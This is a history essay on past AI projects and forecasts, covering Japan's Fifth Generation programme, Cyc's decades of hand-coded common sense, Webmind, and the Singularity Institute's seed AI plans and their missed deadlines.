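McCarthy was reviewing *The Fifth Generation*, a 1983 book by Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems at Stanford, and the science writer Pamela McCorduck. Feigenbaum had given an invited lecture at the Tokyo conference. According to *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018), he praised the project there and called for more international collaboration, then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about it. In the book, he and McCorduck wrote that Japan meant to lead the "knowledge industry" and so become "the dominant industrial power in the world", and that the United States might end up as "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". They wanted a large American project in response. *Computers that think in Japanese?*, a newspaper review by Birss, described the book as "a call to arms" and noted that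 the British electronics entrepreneur Clive Sinclair had endorsed it as essential reading.

The Japanese planners promised near-human intelligence and technical leadership, but the idea that their success would ruin everyone else came from abroad. Garvey points out that the project had no plans for commercial products, let alone for dominating the world economy. McCarthy mocked writers who implied a "battle to the death" that only one country's computer industry could survive.

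Garvey thinks that Feigenbaum used the threat to win back the funding that AI had lost in the 1970s. Feigenbaum later said that the book "definitely helped sell" the Pentagon's new AI programme, which gives this some support but shows only that the warning worked. He may well have believed the warning. He had built his career on expert systems and had reason to think that a country that invested heavily in them would do well.

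Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written the early chatbot ELIZA, was less impressed by the Japanese goals. In a review that Garvey quotes, he observed that 25 years earlier leading American researchers had described very similar goals as close to being achieved. He had Simon and Newell's 1957 talk in mind.

### The American and British programmes

*Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology* (Cusumano, 1989) describes the two main American responses. The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), in Austin, Texas, was a consortium of companies such as Boeing, Motorola and Digital Equipment, which shared the cost of long-term research. One of its projects was Cyc, an attempt to encode common-sense knowledge by hand. The Strategic Computing Initiative was a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with military goals that included tanks that could find their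 own way. Britain's Alvey programme paid companies and universities to work together, on terms set out in the parliamentary record (Hansard, 1983).

| Programme | Money | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan, 1982) | ¥54.15 billion over eleven years | Logic programming, parallel computers |
| MCC (US, 1983) | About $70 million a year by 1989 | Software, chip packaging, chip design, computer architecture and AI |
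| Strategic Computing (US, 1983–84) | $600 million over five years | Parallel computers, vision, speech, language, expert systems |
| Alvey (Britain, 1983) | £350 million over five years, about £200 million of it from government | Software engineering, chips, human–machine interfaces, knowledge-based systems |

*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the Japanese figure and converts it to $416.54 million. Strategic Computing's five-year budget was therefore larger than the Fifth Generation's eleven-year budget. The gap was widest at the start, when the alarm was greatest. Furukawa put spending in the first three years at about ¥8 billion, which is $62 million at Ishikawa's exchange rate and less at the weaker yen of the time. MCC later spent more than that every year. The comparison leaves out Japanese companies' own research, which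 was much larger. But foreign governments were responding to the Fifth Generation in particular, and McCarthy had found only about 40 people working on it.

On 28 April 1983 Lord Trefgarne announced the British government's Alvey programme to the House of Lords and said that the "Japanese initiative" required an appropriate response. When Lord Avebury asked for an up-to-date estimate of Japan's budget, Trefgarne replied that he had no reliable figures beyond those in the committee's report, but was sure the spending was "fairly substantial". Avebury also asked whether Britain might cooperate with Japan on some projects, which Trefgarne did not rule out, but the government had no plans to do so.

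### What the project built

ICOT opened in 1982 with young researchers on loan from companies, and according to Ishikawa the project employed around 100 engineers. They built a series of workstations that ran a version of Prolog, then linked them together, and finally built large parallel inference machines. Cusumano found in 1989 that the hardware was one or two years late. That October the Los Angeles Times reported that the parallel machine had 64 processors instead of the 1,000 originally planned, though scientists at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States praised how well it ran logic programs. The project's managers added an eleventh year to finish and evaluate the system.

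The last machines came much closer to the plan. The IPSJ Computer Museum, run by Japan's Information Processing Society, calls the result the world's fastest and largest computer for processing knowledge. Furukawa's forecasts give a rough idea of its speed. He expected one circuit board in about 2000 to make 20 million inferences per second, 100 times as many as a board in the project's last machines. Each of those boards held one processor, so a processor made about 200,000 inferences per second, and 500 of them working together without losses would have reached 100 million, the bottom of the 1981 target range. He thought a large machine might reach 1 billion, the top of the range, around 2000.

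In the first week of June 1992, the German logician Wolfgang Bibel, whom the project had asked for an outside evaluation, called it "an outstanding success". In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) credited the project with showing that logic could serve as one framework for both machines and software, and with large gains from parallel processing. He tested some of its main hypotheses and judged that all of those had held up. The next day, the *New York Times* described the project as "fizzling to a close" after failing to meet many of its goals or to produce technology that Japan's computer companies wanted. Watkins reproduces the article in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*.

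Bibel had close ties to the project. He had been in contact with its leaders since 1979, had lectured at the 1981 conference, and wrote that he had shared their vision of logic from the beginning. But his report and the newspaper's are compatible, because he was mainly judging whether the research worked, while the newspaper was asking whether anybody needed it. Cusumano reports that an earlier American panel, which examined the project up to 1987, admired the software engineering and found Japanese work on speech, translation and expert systems at least equal to American work. The panel also worried that ICOT had staked so much on logic programming and was ignoring other approaches, including neural networks.

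By 1992 ordinary computers had become so much faster and cheaper that customers had little reason to buy hardware built for a single style of programming, like the project's machines. Most of ICOT's software would not run properly on anything but those machines. The government offered to give the software away, and a two-year follow-on project began moving it to standard computers running the Unix operating system.

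### Was it only basic research?

The project's defenders say critics judged it by the wrong standard. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) argue in *Japan's technology policy* that making Japanese industry more competitive "was never the goal", and that the real aim was basic research to benefit the whole world. They consider the project a success by that measure.

Basic research was a real aim of the Fifth Generation project from the start, but it was one of several, and it came to be seen as the main one only later. In their 1981 report, JIPDEC's planners listed meeting international competition among the roles of the new computers. They also expected the project to help the Japanese computer industry and give the country bargaining power. The same report described Japan's duty to contribute to the world's technology, and the project went on to publish its results, hold international conferences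 and invite foreign institutes to take part. The government paid for everything after companies refused to contribute.

The defence also does not address the 1981 technical goals. Basic research can fail too, and 90% accurate translation was a research goal as much as a commercial one. ICOT's 1992 statement, *Aim of the Project*, described the purpose as using logic programming to combine knowledge processing with parallel processing. A machine could meet that description without translating a sentence. The planners were right that computers could translate and take dictation, but they expected this too soon and chose the wrong method. Programs now do both far better than the planners asked, using neural networks rather than logic programming.

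The training it gave engineers is a better defence of the project. The *New York Times* estimated that the project had taught advanced computer science to hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers, and this benefit did not depend on anyone buying the machines.

### Who was overconfident

The planners were fairly realistic about engineering but overconfident about intelligence. They got a parallel logic machine, late and perhaps near the bottom of the planned speed range, but not the general ability with language that they expected to come with it. McCarthy had predicted almost exactly this result in 1983. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who directed the research, described two criticisms to the *New York Times*, both of them fair: people had first called the project "too reckless" and now faulted it for failing to achieve "such grand goals".

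Foreign governments made a different mistake by overrating a competitor. They had some evidence against the alarm. Cusumano shows that MITI's earlier joint software projects had mostly failed. One, which spent ¥7.5 billion before ending in 1981, produced tools for submitting programs in batches just as programmers were moving to interactive terminals. The Fifth Generation later made a similar mistake by committing early to a technology that the industry then moved away from. But Western observers were thinking of cars, consumer electronics and memory chips, where Japan's record was excellent. The Japanese companies' refusal to pay was also evidence against the alarm, though weaker. Cusumano attributes it partly to the risk and partly to the shared laboratories, which made it hard for any one company to profit from the results.

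This fits Moore and Healy's finding that on hard tasks people tend to rank themselves too low. American researchers knew in detail why their own programs failed at language and common sense, but knew ICOT mostly through its plans. Wartime physicists had similarly overestimated Germany's atomic bomb project. But researchers who warned that Japan was ahead stood to gain financially from being believed, so their public statements may overstate how worried they were.

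The programmes that the alarm helped to create also had mixed results. MCC's members disagreed about what to study and did not always send their best people, and by 1988 only about 30% of its researchers came from member companies. Strategic Computing made slow progress except on parallel computers. Garvey quotes someone at a Strategic Computing conference who already considered the programme a success because "We've got the money," and complains that American experts called the Fifth Generation a failure without holding their own programmes to the same standard.

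## Cyc: forty years of coding common sense by hand

Cyc, an MCC project, outlasted both the consortium and the Japanese programme that had prompted the consortium's founding. Douglas Lenat left Stanford University in 1984 to start Cyc (the name comes from "encyclopedia"), and he was still running it when he died in 2023. He planned to spend about ten years writing down common sense by hand, after which he thought the machine could learn the rest by reading.

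### Where the theory came from

Lenat had already written two discovery programs that stalled. AM, his 1976 doctoral project, started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics for finding interesting new concepts. It rediscovered prime numbers, but then went on to produce trivial arithmetic. Lenat concluded that it had exhausted its heuristics, so he wrote Eurisko, which could also invent new heuristics. Eurisko helped him win a wargame tournament in 1981, though he gave himself 60% of the credit. Eventually it too stopped finding anything useful. He thought people avoid this because they can draw analogies from an enormous stock of ordinary knowledge.

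Expert systems also seemed to lack common sense. Lenat often told the story of a medical program that diagnosed his rusty car with measles because he had described its reddish spots. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a 2006 paper by Kathy Panton and colleagues at Lenat's company, Cycorp, attributes these mistakes mainly to missing knowledge, such as "Inanimate objects don't get diseases".

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued in *CYC* that each piece of knowledge makes the next one easier to add. Suppose Cyc has rules about warfare, and someone has told it that treating a disease is like fighting an enemy. It can then take a rule about using infiltrators to weaken an enemy from within and draft a medical version for a person to correct. The more rules Cyc has, the more likely it is to have one worth copying. Lenat compared this to priming a pump. People would enter knowledge by hand until Cyc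 could follow ordinary text. Cyc would then read on its own, and when it reached the limits of human knowledge, it would run its own experiments.

AM and Eurisko were evidence for only part of this theory. They suggested that a program with little general knowledge will get stuck, but they could not show that a program with a lot of it would start to learn by itself.

### From facts and rules to a conclusion

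Lenat and his colleagues illustrated the task with two sentences that John McCarthy had suggested: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." Readers assume that Wellington was still alive and had heard the news, but an encyclopedia would not bother to say so. In a simplified version of Cyc's language, with relation names made up for this example, the missing knowledge looks like this:

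```
(saddenedBy Wellington DeathOfNapoleon)

(implies (saddenedBy ?P ?E) (heardOf ?P ?E))
(implies (heardOf ?P ?E) (aliveAfter ?P ?E))

Query: (aliveAfter Wellington DeathOfNapoleon)
```

The first line is a fact. The next two are rules about any person ?P and event ?E. Someone saddened by an event has heard of it, and someone who has heard of an event was alive after it happened. The program works back from the query, as in the Prolog example from the Fifth Generation project. Wellington was alive after the death if he had heard of it, and he had heard of it if it saddened him, which is the fact stored in the first line. The answer is yes, and the program can print each step.

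Most everyday rules have exceptions, so Cyc treats many of them as true by default. It will conclude that a bird called Pingu can fly, then withdraw the conclusion if someone adds that Pingu is a penguin. It also sorts statements by context, so "Socrates is alive" can be true of 450 BC and false of 1995. General-purpose reasoning over millions of statements was very slow, so Cycorp wrote more than 1,100 specialised reasoning programs. In 2010 it turned off its most general reasoning program because the system ran faster without it.

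The harder problem was how much there was to write. Lenat (1995) gave examples such as "You have to be awake to eat" and the fact that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Missing rules led to strange results. Cyc once concluded that a bronze statue would still be a statue after it melted, because its rules said that bronze stays bronze when it melts and nobody had added a rule about statues.

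### The predictions and their deadlines

Lenat gave dates for his predictions more often than most people in this field. He and Guha argued in their 1990 midterm report, *CYC*, that the project might conclude within five years. Other predictions appear in their 1989 book and in magazine interviews, including Wood's 2005 profile, *The Cost of Common Sense*.

| Prediction | Source | What had happened by the deadline |
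|---|---|---|
| Code all or nearly all of a 30,000-article encyclopedia in about a decade | Lenat and colleagues, 1985 | The team had given up coding encyclopedia articles by about 1990 |
| By about 2000, nobody would think of having a computer without Cyc | Lenat and Guha's book, 1989 | A few companies and government agencies used it |
| The project might be finished by 1995 | Lenat and Guha, 1990 | Cyc could not learn by reading, and work continued |
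| About 10 million facts by 1994 or 1995, enough for Cyc to learn more easily by reading than from people | *Scientific American*, 1991 | About 1 million facts and rules |
| Cyc would begin learning by reading and discovery within ten years | Lenat, 1995 | People still had to enter or check what it learned |
| A generally intelligent machine by 2020 or 2025 | *BusinessWeek* and *Forbes*, 1997–98 | Cyc was not one |
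| With volunteers' help, 100 million facts and rules by 2007, and everything humanity knows by 2011 | *Lingua Franca* and *Computerworld*, 2001–02 | Still only about 15 million in 2015 |
| Cyc might one day underlie countless programs, but this could easily take two more decades | Wood, 2005 | It did not by 2025 |

Lenat's predicted date for general intelligence may look reasonable in hindsight, because by 2025 companies training neural networks had come much closer to it than Cyc had. But he was wrong about the method.

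In March 2016, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* announced that Cyc was ready for commercial use. Lenat spoke of "the doneness of Cyc" and said that most of what remained to be added was specialist knowledge, in fields such as finance and cancer medicine. A year earlier he had said that the pump was 95% primed, with about 15 million facts and rules, which implies a full total of about 16 million. Cycorp reported more than 25 million in 2021, and *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) said that people were still checking every addition by hand.

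### The cost estimates

The 1985 plan estimated that entering the encyclopedia would take about 150 person-years, based on 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long, entered at a paragraph a day. It said the early part, which the researchers would do themselves, would go much more slowly. In a Time-Life book the next year, Lenat estimated that completing Cyc would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that.

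By 2017 Cyc had taken about 2,000 person-years and contained about 24 million rules and other assertions. The labour estimate was close, but the rule estimate was too low by a factor of about 100, or about 50 if "twice that" applied to the rules too. The factor depends on what one counts. In a 2017 column for Cognitive World, Lenat wrote that Cyc knew 15 million things, which is still 60 times his original figure.

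Lenat's labour estimate was less accurate than the match makes it look, because he was estimating what it would take to finish, and Cyc used all 2,000 person-years without starting to learn by itself. Any project that employs 60 people for 33 years will use about 2,000 person-years, whatever it achieves. The staff also worked much faster than he had expected, adding about 12,000 assertions per person-year instead of 250. Some of these were probably simpler than the rules he had in mind in 1986, but Cyc clearly didn't fall short because the staff entered them too slowly.

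The cost in money is less certain. Cycorp says on its website that $100 million of research money went into Cyc in about its first decade. A *Stanford Magazine* article put the total at $60 million as late as 2002, so the two figures can't both be right.

### Liu's study and Cyc's defenders

In April 2025 Yuxi Liu published a long history of Cyc based on Lenat's papers, interviews and deleted web pages. Tsai (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, quotes Liu's conclusion that Cyc "has failed" after about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years.

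Liu found detailed public accounts of only two uses of Cyc. One was a database of terrorist groups and attacks for the US government, and the other was a system that answered researchers' questions about heart patients at the Cleveland Clinic. In both, Cyc suggested possible meanings for parts of a question and the user picked the right ones, so neither required Cyc to understand ordinary text without help. Liu saw no evidence that Cyc's common sense gave Cycorp an advantage over companies such as IBM and Oracle, which sold similar services.

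That lack of evidence is partly due to secrecy. Cycorp published little, removed most of its technical documentation from the web around 2015, and did not answer Liu's questions. But people sympathetic to the approach also complained about the missing evidence. Davis (2016), in *Evaluating CYC*, wrote that most AI researchers considered Cyc an elaborate failure, and urged Cycorp to pick any task and show Cyc doing it impressively.

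Lenat did offer one piece of evidence that general knowledge was useful. In 2019 he said that the Cleveland project had needed 120,000 new assertions, but that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's questions were already in its knowledge base. If this is right, knowledge did carry over from one field to another, consistent with his theory. The figures do not show whether a simpler system built just for the clinic would have answered equally well.

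Cyc's defenders also point to Cycorp's survival. The company supported itself for decades without debt, and in 2005 Wood found that it had 54 employees, whose paid services funded the research. This is impressive, since almost every other expert-system company of the 1980s had disappeared. But in 2018 Lenat told a meeting of veterans of the field, "We are the last surviving large expert system company," although he had started Cyc because he thought expert systems would never be enough.

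The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has spent his career arguing that AI should combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. In *Doug Lenat 1950-2023*, he credits Lenat with being the first to try really hard to make symbolic AI work, and thinks Lenat showed part of the way. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) called Cyc a "magnificent experiment" that showed the need to go beyond logic, though Wolfram never managed to use it himself.

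In their 2023 paper, Lenat and Marcus proposed combining Cyc with language models. They argued that language models produce plausible text that may be false, whereas Cyc can show every step of its reasoning and the source of each piece of knowledge. They listed 16 things that a trustworthy AI should be able to do and said neither approach was enough alone. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) uses their list, but describes Cyc's reception outside Cycorp as lukewarm, possibly because the system is closed.

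Reasoning that people can check is valuable even if Cyc never learns to read. But Liu points out that the proposal undermines Lenat's original theory. Lenat had always said that a program needs a large stock of common sense before it can understand ordinary language, and that a neural network starting from nothing could not acquire that common sense. Now he wanted language models to translate English into Cyc's language. He and Marcus also thought ChatGPT was often better than Cyc at understanding text. If a network can do that translation well, it has learned from text much of what Lenat thought people had to write down first.

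### What could have changed Lenat's mind in 1995?

By 1995 Cyc had missed its first big deadline, but that alone did not refute the theory. That year's progress report, *CYC*, put the effort so far at a person-century, a tenth of Lenat's 1986 minimum, so he could reasonably say that he had not finished the experiment. But he could always say this, because the theory did not specify how much knowledge was enough. His own figure went from 250,000 rules in 1986 to 10 million facts in 1991 and, by implication, about 16 million assertions in 2015.

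Lenat did set some tests in advance. The 1985 plan listed eight goals and what the team would do if it missed each one. The strictest was to code one example of each of about 400 kinds of encyclopedia article. If that was not within reach after a few years, it would be "time to rethink the entire project". This tested whether people could write the knowledge down, but the doubtful part of the theory was whether a machine would then learn from it. The plan called for much milder responses to failure there. If Cyc did not improve other AI programs, the team might just have to wait until it was bigger. If the encyclopedia was nowhere near finished after a decade, there would be "serious replanning", perhaps with more staff.

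The same plan contained the beginnings of a better test, which was to count the new common-sense entries each article required. In 1985 each article required dozens, and Lenat and his colleagues predicted that this would fall to about one entry per ten articles after the first few thousand articles. Long before Cyc was complete, they could have checked whether the number was falling. But the team stopped coding articles, and nobody seems to have replaced the measure.

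A replacement test would have been easy to design in 1995. Lenat could have taken a fixed set of newspaper paragraphs, run Cyc with a tenth, a third and all of its million assertions, and timed how long people took to correct its reading in each case. If knowledge makes learning easier, the time should have fallen sharply. If it had hardly changed between 100,000 assertions and a million, there would have been little reason to expect a breakthrough at ten million. The published figures don't show whether learning got easier, because they measure different tasks. In 1994 Lenat and Guha wrote that Cyc could handle the grammar of about 75% of the sentences in *USA Today* news stories, and in 2006 Lenat's team reported that a semi-automatic system turned text into correct statements about half the time.

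The slow growth of the knowledge base was another warning. Around 1990 Lenat and Guha said they had about a million assertions, or 0.1% of common sense, and that Cyc would need 10% to 50% before it could learn by itself. They expected to get there by 1995, which meant growing at least a hundredfold in five years. In 1995 Cyc still had about a million assertions. The team had spent part of that time rewriting everything in a more powerful language, which explains some of the delay, but six years later Cyc had only 1.5 million.

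Lenat knew that tests like this mattered. In 1991 he and Edward Feigenbaum wrote that progress in AI depends on experiments that can prove researchers wrong. But nobody who paid for Cyc had much reason to insist on one. MCC had promised long-term funding, and later customers wanted working software, whether or not it supported a theory of learning. Lenat may also have misunderstood his own system. Liu quotes anonymous former employees who said programmers sometimes wrote special code to produce answers that Lenat believed Cyc had derived from general principles. Nobody has confirmed these accounts.

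He was also sure that machines could not learn common sense from data. For decades he dismissed attempts to make them do so as a search for a "free lunch", so he did not count neural networks' progress with language as evidence against him. In 2019 he wrote in *Forbes* that such systems could recognise patterns but "don't really understand anything".

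## Webmind and the Singularity Institute: small teams that planned to build the first AI

By 2001 other groups thought they could build a thinking machine much faster than Cyc's team could. One was Webmind Inc., a New York company started by the mathematician Ben Goertzel. A week after Webmind closed, he wrote that Cyc's team had worked for seventeen years and did not have "a heck of a lot to show for it". Another was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit whose three founders planned a program that would keep improving itself until it surpassed people. Both groups believed they had worked out the right design and mostly needed time and money to build it.

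### A mind made of small agents

Before starting the company, Goertzel had described his theory of mind, the "psynet model", in four academic books. The theory describes a mind as a large population of small programs, or agents. Each agent acts partly on its own, looks for patterns in the others and can create new agents. Goertzel expected intelligence to emerge from their interaction. In *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (2001), he recalls that he tried for years to turn the theory into rigorous mathematics and failed, and admits that the theory "didn't tell you exactly how to build a thinking machine". His 1994 prototype used up the computer's memory and did little else.

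Webmind's engineers sorted their agents into modules for reasoning, language, learning by simulated evolution, and feelings and goals. Suppose the system is reading business news. One kind of agent detects that "merger" and "layoffs" often appear together. The reasoning agents can then investigate whether mergers lead to layoffs. Evolutionary agents combine and mutate existing concepts to form new ones, such as "companies about to cut staff", and the reasoning agents assess whether they are useful.

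Goertzel wanted the finished program to read everything on the Internet and publish its own conclusions there. He thought this would help turn the whole network into a "global brain".

### Almost there in 1999, 2000 and 2001

The six founders got their first outside money in early 1998, enough for about three months. Goertzel describes their goal as "creating and commercializing the world's first truly intelligent computer program". He was confident that they knew how to build it and that they were ahead of everyone else. Even after the company closed, he thought every other AI team had reached a dead end.

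In 1999 the modules began to work together, and the team thought that "real intelligence was just around the corner". But the code became so hard to manage that they rewrote the core from scratch. By the end of 2000 they had written nearly all of the new code and again believed they were close to succeeding. They planned to teach the system like a baby, but when they finished version 0.5 early in 2001, the first to run all the modules together across many machines, they found that it was hundreds of times too slow to teach.

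Webmind also had hundreds of settings that affected one another, such as how speculative its inferences should be. Even 100 settings with two possible values each would allow 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about a million trillion trillion. The engineers had to find good values by experiment, but the system was too slow for them to try many. Today's neural networks have billions of adjustable numbers, but training sets them automatically.

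Goertzel had two main reasons for thinking the design was complete. During 2000 the team stopped needing new kinds of agents, and they found they could open any textbook on psychology or cognitive science and explain how their design handled every aspect of the mind in it. This was weak evidence, because a theory in which agents find patterns in other agents is flexible enough to describe almost anything. Testing whether the system could learn something would have been much better, but the team had not got that far. Webmind was supposed to learn language through experience in a simple simulated world. For instance, it would understand "moving house" by comparing it with moving files between directories. This part did not work yet when the company closed, though Goertzel thought it might work in a few months.

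### Why Webmind closed

Webmind nearly went bankrupt several times. A *Wall Street Journal* column brought in money from wealthy readers, a friend of Goertzel's made a large loan, and in 1999 a small Chicago venture capital firm invested, as did Andy Siciliano, a former derivatives trader who became chief executive. One of the Chicago partners pitched the company as "the best cocktail party investment you'll ever see", saying investors would be very rich if it succeeded and could say they had been in on "a really interesting swindle" if it failed. Goertzel thought only a few of the early investors understood the technology, so their investment is weak evidence that the design was good.

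The company grew to about 130 people, 60 of them in Brazil. When it closed on 2 April 2001, it had a program that predicted financial markets partly from the news, and another that sorted documents into categories. Goertzel says the second was 98% accurate, compared with 40–60% for competing products. Both programs used pieces of code from the AI Engine, the team's name for its thinking machine, but neither ran on the full engine. The full engine worked, but it was too slow for most products, and Goertzel called it "¾ finished". One of the Brazilian engineers had just rewritten its most important parts in about 5,000 lines of code, compared with more than 750,000 for the whole system.

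He blamed the closure partly on bad luck. An overseas media company had agreed to invest, then pulled out after eight months of negotiation, and Webmind lost more money when a scandal broke about another investor. Because of the dot-com crash, many companies interested in Webmind's products could no longer afford them or were putting off the decision. He also blamed the company's own mistakes, especially its marketing and its failure to find a product that was easy to sell. But he didn't think slow progress on AI had to end the company, since Cyc had survived for years without producing a thinking machine either.

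That reasonably explains the bankruptcy, but not why there was no thinking machine. Goertzel compared his team to engineers who run out of money when their rocket lacks only its nosecone. But rocket engineers can calculate how much thrust they need and test an engine before the rocket is complete. Nobody had a comparable theory of intelligence, so the team had no way to tell whether its system was "three-quarters finished".

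After the closure, a few dozen Brazilians and a handful of Americans kept working on the engine without pay. One former employee went home to Bulgaria to build a simpler thinking machine alone, which he said would take three months. Goertzel went on to a new company, Novamente. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he became the Singularity Institute's director of research in 2007, and the next year Novamente and the institute helped to start OpenCog, an open-source project that he directed. Google paid for 11 interns to work on it that summer, and it remained central to his research at the institute until 2010. None of these projects produced the general intelligence he was after. He lacked money in 2001, but a quarter of a century later it seems unlikely that this was the only obstacle.

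### The seed AI plan

Eliezer Yudkowsky was a self-taught 20-year-old when he published a plan for reaching the "Singularity", meaning the creation of an intelligence greater than ours. He founded the Singularity Institute that July with Brian and Sabine Atkins. His plan was to write a seed AI, a program that would start out less intelligent than a person but could redesign itself to be more intelligent, then use that greater intelligence to redesign itself again.

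A self-improving program can keep making large gains only if each round of improvement helps enough with the next. If each round adds half as much as the one before, the total never exceeds twice the first gain, but if each adds at least as much as the one before, the total grows without limit. Lenat's Eurisko, which could invent new rules of thumb, had improved itself for a while and then stalled. Yudkowsky considered Eurisko the best existing example of a seed AI, or of any AI, and thought that a better design would continue to improve.

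In *Milestones for GISAI*, a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (2001) broke the work of building an AI into steps. First the separate parts would have to work, then combine to produce a single thought the programmers had planned. Next the AI would have to form its own concepts. For example, programmers would give it the concept "three billiard balls", delete it, and see whether the AI could form it again when it was useful. From there it would work up to "three" and finally to "number". Yudkowsky guessed that a system partway through these steps could learn tic-tac-toe.

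All this belonged to the first of three stages, in which the AI would acquire general intelligence. In the second, it would understand its own design well enough to rewrite itself in machine code, the basic instructions a processor carries out. In the third, people would mostly teach it rather than program it, until it no longer needed them. Yudkowsky thought this stage would probably be the fastest. The early milestones were specific enough for other people to check, unlike anything Lenat offered for his theory of learning, but the message gave no dates for them.

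### 2010, "with 2005 being preferable"

Yudkowsky announced the Singularity Institute's plan on 1 January 2000 in *SITE* (2000), writing, "Assuming we get started soon, the target date is 2010." Yudkowsky (2000) was more careful in the plan itself, *The Plan to Singularity*, writing that the target "should be set at 2010, with 2005 being preferable", and adding that this was "not the most likely date".

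He chose 2010 because he feared that someone would use nanotechnology, machines that could build things atom by atom, to destroy humanity unless a superhuman AI came first. In 1999 he had guessed, wrongly, that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". The same year he had called 2020 the most realistic estimate for when a seed AI would surpass people. The 2010 target was therefore the date by which he thought the world needed the AI, and it would be unfair to score it as a forecast.

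By 2001 the institute had estimated that its "final-stage AI" would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010", as quoted by Ben Garfinkel (2022) in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. The institute called this "only a guess" that depended heavily on funding. Nova (2004), in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute*, reprinted a much vaguer description, which said that people would be able to create smarter-than-human intelligence in "the next few years or decades", perhaps by enhancing the human brain instead of building an AI. By the end of 2020 nobody had built an AI that surpassed people in general, and the institute had not built a seed AI.

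### Flare

The institute also wanted a new programming language, called Flare. Programmers would write everything in XML, a format that labels each piece of information. A record of a payment might look like this:

```
<payment>
  <amount>40</amount>
  <note>This customer usually pays late</note>
</payment>
```

In Flare, programmers could have attached notes to a program's data and to its instructions. A program that adds up payments could ignore a note on a payment, while one that predicts next month's income could use it. Yudkowsky thought people reason in much the same way, by noting arbitrary facts about things. He hoped that in a later version of Flare, programs would essentially be thoughts in the AI.

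When he published the plan, he had half a megabyte of notes on Flare but no finished design, and he apologised for "aggravated vaporware". The institute formally started the project in July 2001. The Flare documentation, which Garfinkel quotes, had a foreword titled "Earth Needs Flare" and promised that the language would solve problems that programmers could not realistically solve in any other. The institute cancelled Flare in 2003.

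Flare's failure shows how the institute judged its own work, but it is weaker evidence about seed AI. Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that the milestones for seed AI had "nothing to do with Flare", which was only a more powerful tool, though he also called Flare necessary.

### One deep insight and a basement

At first Yudkowsky doubted that a small team could build the first AI. In his plan, he described a true mind as "too complex to be developed by any one project" with realistic funding. He wanted thousands of volunteers and companies to build up an AI industry, as they had built up the Web, and the institute to build the seed AI on top of that. He expected the institute to grow to a couple of dozen people. He wrote that a staff of that size might not be enough to finish by 2005 or 2010, but that "given unlimited time" the institute would probably not need funding for a larger one.

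In September 2000, five weeks after the institute opened, Yudkowsky marked much of the plan as obsolete. A private research team would now design the seed AI in three stages, and might not need an industry. He said he now understood seed AI better, and cited the new version of his design document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*. Nobody had built anything in the meantime, but like Goertzel, he had become more confident because his design seemed more complete. In 2005 he still wrote that a deeper theory would save time and let the institute manage with fewer people, though "those few people will have to be brilliant".

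The economist Robin Hanson challenged this picture in a long debate with Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. Yudkowsky imagined "a brain in a box in a basement". A team much like existing AI teams would combine some deep new insights with published science and write an AI clever enough to reprogram itself. The AI would then improve so quickly that the rest of the world could not catch up. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and what he called content, the knowledge or data a system has to work with. If those mattered most, a few clever people would be at a great disadvantage.

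Garfinkel lists Yudkowsky's main arguments. A person's genome takes up less than a gigabyte, so the instructions for building a brain can't be very long. Judging by what neuroscientists had learned, the brain did not look much more complicated than an operating system. Human and chimpanzee brains have mostly the same design, but only humans do science, so a small change in design can make an enormous difference. And natural selection, a very simple process, had produced the human mind.

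These are decent arguments that a short program could be intelligent, but much weaker arguments that a small team could write one and run it without much computing power. Garfinkel points out that a human-level system might need fewer than 10 million lines of code and still be limited mainly by computing power. Natural selection, for example, is simple to describe but took billions of years and an immense number of organisms to produce us. A chimpanzee can't use human knowledge, but a human who grew up without language or culture would not do much science either.

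Since then the evidence has mostly supported Hanson on these two points. Companies built today's leading systems with enormous amounts of data and computing power, and Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei succeeded with early bets on systems that learn. But Hanson had not foreseen this kind of learning, and had praised Cyc, whose content people typed in by hand. The debate also did not settle whether an AI that can do its own research will improve suddenly or gradually. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders still expect a sudden jump, and the record can't rule one out because it covers only systems that people improved.

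Yudkowsky's forecast was extraordinary, but Garfinkel makes it sound more extreme than it was in one respect. He writes that Yudkowsky thought the economy could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. Hanson had brought up that figure, and Garfinkel's footnote gives Yudkowsky's reply that it "doesn't sound right" except perhaps at the very end, after some years of work on the AI and further steps to reach nanotechnology.

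### When the institute stopped trying to build it

The institute, which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, gave up on building AI quickly before it reconsidered building AI at all. MIRI's 2024 strategy update says its founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky then concluded that this assumption was completely wrong. A very intelligent program could have any goals, so someone would have to work out how to give it good ones, a problem researchers now call alignment. MIRI's history page dates this change to between 2000 and 2003.

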